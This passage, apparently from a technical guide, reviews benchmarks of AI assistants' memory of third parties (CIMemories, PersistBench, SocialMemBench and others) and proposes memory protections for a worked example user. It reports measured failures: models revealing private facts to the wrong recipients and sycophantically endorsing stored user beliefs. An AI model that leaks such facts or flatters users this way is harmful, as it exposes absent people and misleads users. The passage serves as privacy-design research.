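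*LongMemEval* contains 500 questions based on a list of 164 user attributes. Other people appear only in passing, as in a question about where the user went on their latest family trip. Two of its question types are still worth copying. One tests whether the assistant notices that a fact has changed, and the other is about something the user never mentioned, such as the fish in a tank they don't own.

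*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can infer users' preferences from ordinary requests. It includes users who ask the chatbot not to remember something, and preferences that belong to someone else, such as those in a message another person wrote. OpenAI models from 2025 correctly answered 42.1% of questions about users' own preferences, but only 17.5% of questions that required telling other people's preferences from the user's. Although the second figure varied widely between models and settings, it suggests that a memory store may record many facts under the wrong person even before any protection is applied.

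*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers more social situations than its predecessor. It uses invented lives for 200 users, built around anonymized social media data. The tasks include replying to a friend's message. Replies are scored on how they treat friends and strangers, whether they expose private matters and whether they rely on outdated memories. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 working through a coding agent, scored 53.7% overall.

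That study also compared ways of supplying the user's history. One task checked whether a chatbot avoided mentioning a sensitive event, such as a divorce, when it was irrelevant to the question. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 38.0% with the full history and 60.2% with a short written memory. GPT-5.5 scored 64.2% with the full history, 63.1% with a written memory and 58.4% with Mem0. Replacing the full history with a shorter memory improved Gemini's score but not GPT-5.5's, which is a reason to rerun the test whenever the builder changes models. The events had happened to the users themselves, so the scores don't measure how well the systems avoid mentioning a friend's divorce.

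*SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) is the benchmark with the most material about relationships. It contains generated chats for 43 invented groups, including families, close friends and neighbors, and 1,031 questions about the members. On a scale from 0 to 1, four memory tools (Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Cognee) averaged 0.12 to 0.18, while a plain search of the original messages scored 0.346. Owolabi deliberately used a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the answers, but stronger models didn't close the gap.

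Much of the loss came from how the tools file facts. When Sarah makes a remark about Mike, some of them store it as a fact about Sarah. Owolabi built an experimental version that files each fact under the person it describes. It scored 0.78 on attributing statements and views to the right person, compared with 0.25 to 0.46 for the four tools. An entity-aware filter also needs to know whom each fact describes, so identifying that person could improve answers as well as privacy.

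The tools also did badly on what one person knows about another, scoring 0.05 to 0.10. Maya's dinner depends on this, since her parents don't know about the pregnancy. The results also suggest adding an eighth version to the test that searches the original chats, to show how much the memory software loses before any protection is applied.

The members of these groups talk to each other, however, and the questions have reference answers. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) points out that tests of group memory mostly cover who said what or which value is current, and don't show whether a system can use the right memory to respond well to a request. None of these benchmarks combines absent third parties, requests for advice and protections that the tester can switch on and off. A builder will have to write a test that does, borrowing question types from all of these benchmarks.

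### How often memory reaches the wrong recipient

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models with memory reveal information they shouldn't. The researchers generated ten user profiles, averaging 147 facts each, on subjects such as health, money and relationships. Each profile had about 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord to negotiate a lease. GPT-5 labeled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task, taking the viewpoints of people with strong, moderate and weak concern for privacy. The researchers scored only the labels on which all three viewpoints agreed, so the violations they counted were clear.

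Each model received the whole profile and wrote every message five times. The violation score is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once in a task where they were inappropriate. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that a message included.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
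| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

One message to a financial aid office mentioned a change in the user's blood pressure medication. The models often picked the right area of the user's life but couldn't tell which details from it the recipient needed.

Violations build up with use. If a model has a 2% chance of revealing a fact in any one message, it has a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of revealing it at least once in 40 messages. GPT-5's violation score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. A builder who tests only one answer per request will therefore underestimate what an assistant reveals over a year.

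The most useful experiment for deciding what to store kept the number of necessary facts fixed and gradually added inappropriate ones. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while the completeness of its messages stayed flat. This supports filtering, but the researchers knew in advance which facts each task needed, whereas a filter has to predict which requests will come later.

Instructions to protect privacy worked less well because they lowered completeness along with violations. Training may work better. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model trained to judge what each situation calls for kept its violation score below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the untrained model. Better judgment would reduce leaks in the model's answers, but it wouldn't protect Tom from someone who steals the memory store.

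The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. The profiles describe the users themselves, though some facts also involve other people, such as a spouse's infidelity. The study has no separate score for those facts.

### When memories make answers worse

An irrelevant memory can also worsen an answer that only the user sees. *PersistBench* tests this with 500 pairs of a memory store and a request. In 200 of them, the store contains facts from an unrelated part of the user's life. Another 200 ask for an objective answer while the store contains beliefs or traits that might lead the model to agree with the user, a failure known as sycophancy. In the remaining 100, a good answer requires the memories, so a model that ignores its memory would do poorly on them.

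Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for irrelevant memories, 97.8% for sycophancy and 16.5% for useful memories. In the first two groups, one bad answer out of three counted as a failure. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates in those two groups, at 4% for irrelevant memories and 59% for sycophancy, but it failed to make full use of useful memories in 23% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 2% of cases with useful memories, but its failure rate was 18% for irrelevant memories and 87.5% for sycophancy.

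These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers searched for combinations that made models fail, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The comparisons between conditions are more useful to a builder. When the researchers paired each request at random with another user's memories, intrusions fell by a factor of 2 to 12. The intrusions came from particular memories that resembled the request but weren't relevant to it.

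Models applied the user's own traits to another person in a similar situation in 45.1% of the cases designed to provoke this error. If Maya's memory store records that she dreads confrontation, an assistant might advise her as though Tom did too. A test of conversation advice should include a few cases that pair the user with someone in a similar situation.

The sycophancy results matter most for advice about conflicts. In the test, models tended to endorse stored beliefs about subjects such as work, politics and identity. A stored judgment like "Tom is unreliable" would probably also push the assistant to take Maya's side.

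The researchers also tried withholding memories from the prompt. Their strictest similarity threshold cut intrusions from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures on useful memories rose from 20% to 97%. When a separate model chose which memories to include, intrusions fell from 50% to 31%, failures on useful memories rose from 19% to 27%, and sycophancy hardly changed. Storing less can improve answers, but only if the software removes the right facts. *PersistBench* recommends either not storing problematic memories or not reusing them indiscriminately, although its experiments filtered memories when retrieving them, not when saving them.

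### Maya's two requests

The entries and answers below are made-up examples, not output from an assistant. Suppose Maya mentions all seven facts on 20 February 2027. On 10 March she asks for a menu for the 14th that she can forward to her parents. In June, after Tom has finished his treatment, she asks for help preparing to talk to him about her budget. In the version that uses only expiry dates, sensitive facts about third parties expire after 30 days.

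| Version | Entries about others on 10 March | Menu | Advice about Tom in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third-party facts | None | Lamb with a peanut sauce, unless Maya lists everyone's needs | General tips on asking for money |
| Unprotected | All seven | No meat or peanuts, plus a note on pregnancy that her parents read | Write to him first, and go gently because he is in treatment |
| Filter | Five, without the pregnancy and the depression | No meat or peanuts, but a mousse with raw egg | Write to him first |
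| Save prompts, careful answers | The same five, after seven questions | As with the filter | Write to him first |
| Save prompts, "Keep" every time | All seven, after seven questions | As with the unprotected store | As with the unprotected store |
| Pseudonyms | All seven, without names | As with the unprotected store, because the phone restores the names | As with the unprotected store |
| Expiry dates | All seven | As with the unprotected store | Write to him first |
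| All four | Five, without names and with dates | As with the filter | Write to him first |

Pseudonyms neither improve nor worsen the answers Maya gets, because they protect Ana and Tom only from people who read the stored memory. Expiry dates help Tom by June but take effect too late to help Ana. By June, Tom's diagnosis is out of date and would lead Maya to treat him as ill, so the advice about him is better without it.

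With the filter on, the assistant may suggest dishes with raw egg for the dinner, which are a risk for a pregnant guest. The assistant can reduce this risk by ending every menu with a question such as "Is there anything else I should leave out?" Maya can then reply "raw egg and soft cheese" without giving a reason. The builder should score both the first menu and the one that follows her reply, because a user in a hurry may forward the first.

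When all four protections run together, the assistant filters each fact, asks a question if necessary, replaces names and sets a date. None of Maya's seven facts leads to a question, so the next table adds the friend who uses a wheelchair.

| Fact | Filter | Question to Maya | Stored entry | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is Maya's sister | Store | None | PERSON_1 is the user's sister | None |
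| Ana is vegetarian | Store | None | PERSON_1 is vegetarian | Ask in February 2029 |
| Ana is pregnant; their parents don't know | Drop | None | None | – |
| Ana visits on 14 March | Store | None | PERSON_1 visits on 14 March 2027 | Delete on 15 March |
| Tom is in treatment for depression | Drop | None | None | – |
| Tom prefers written proposals | Store | None | PERSON_2, the user's manager, prefers written proposals | Ask in March 2028 |
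| Leo is 7 and has a peanut allergy | Cut his age | None | PERSON_4, the user's son, is allergic to peanuts | Ask every February; never delete without an answer |
| A friend uses a wheelchair | Hold | Maya chooses "Keep" | PERSON_5, a friend, needs step-free access | Ask in February 2028; delete if Maya doesn't answer |

Using this store, the assistant could answer the first request by suggesting vegetable curry and rice, then apple crumble, with no meat or peanuts, and asking whether it should leave out anything else. For the second, it could suggest sending Tom a one-page proposal two days before the meeting and using the meeting for his questions.

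The protections don't cover what Maya says in the current conversation. If she mentions the pregnancy while asking for the menu, the assistant still has to keep the pregnancy out of the text she forwards. The test should include requests that contain a secret as well as requests made after one was shared.

### Comparing the techniques across tasks

No published study appears to have measured all four techniques on relationship-heavy tasks. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) comes closest to testing a combination. It presents SP-Mem, a system that limits sensitive details when it writes a memory, stores them in a separate partition and checks whether a request justifies retrieving them. The paper reports better personalization with less needless exposure. However, SP-Mem is designed for users' own information and includes neither save prompts nor expiry dates.

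In the next table, the four task columns are judgments based on how each technique works. Only the last column reports measurements.

| Technique | Event planning | Caregiving | Conflict advice | Preparing a conversation | Nearest measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Small loss if it keeps diets, access needs and dates | Large loss unless it exempts people in the user's care | Some loss, because it may drop early incidents | Small loss if it keeps how the person communicates | Choosing memories with a model cut intrusions from 50% to 31% and raised failures on useful ones from 19% to 27% (*PersistBench*) |
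| Save prompts | Small loss, with some interruptions | Many questions, unless the user can approve a whole category for one person | Some loss, because users may refuse before they see a pattern | Small loss | None for answer quality |
| Pseudonyms | Small loss if needs stay readable | Dangerous if they also hide medicines or allergies | Small loss if each person keeps one placeholder | Small loss | Accuracy on memory questions fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points in the MemPrivacy test |
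| Expiry dates | Small loss if birthdays repeat | Dangerous if silence deletes a safety fact | Large loss unless saved records are exempt | Some loss if the last agreement has expired | None for these tasks |
| All four | Small loss, plus one question about other needs | Acceptable only with exemptions for care | Largest loss, unless users can save records deliberately | Small loss | None |

Caregiving and conflict advice are the tasks to test first, because a default that works well for dinners can fail badly there.

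### Settings for three kinds of product

A **general assistant** should have the filter on by default, with an exemption for people in the user's care. It should ask only about the few sensitive facts that users are likely to need again, and put a date on all other entries. If it runs entirely on the provider's servers, roles such as "the user's sister" are simpler than placeholders. *What should AI forget?* (2026), a study of users, supports protecting sensitive information by default, because people often fail to make the right privacy choice at the right moment. Its design lets users choose the protected categories when they set up the assistant. The study concerned users' own disclosures, but a builder could add a category such as "health of people I look after" to the setup screen.

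A workplace assistant needs stricter rules, since the people in its memory work with the user and perhaps use the same system. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues simulated office tasks in which an agent had to pass on essential information and withhold sensitive context, and found violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9%. Closed fields for role, current project, preferred way of communicating and dated agreements would cover most requests. The assistant should drop colleagues' health information without asking, keep each employee's memory separate and delete entries when people stop working together. Pseudonyms add little protection, because coworkers can recognize each other from a job title. An employee who wants to document mistreatment needs a record that the employer can't read. If the product can't provide one, the assistant should tell the employee to keep the record elsewhere.

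In a **companion app**, users talk a lot about their partners, relatives and friends, so a strict filter would remove most of the product's value. The app can keep relations and dated events, replace names on the phone and let users mark records that never expire. It should leave questions about what to save for a later review, because they are unwelcome in the middle of a conversation about a breakup. Events are safer to store than the user's judgments of people, because models readily agree with stored beliefs. The app also shouldn't bring up painful events unprompted. In *PersonaMem-v3*, systems that could message users first scored only 32.4% to 64.1% on staying silent about a recent painful event.
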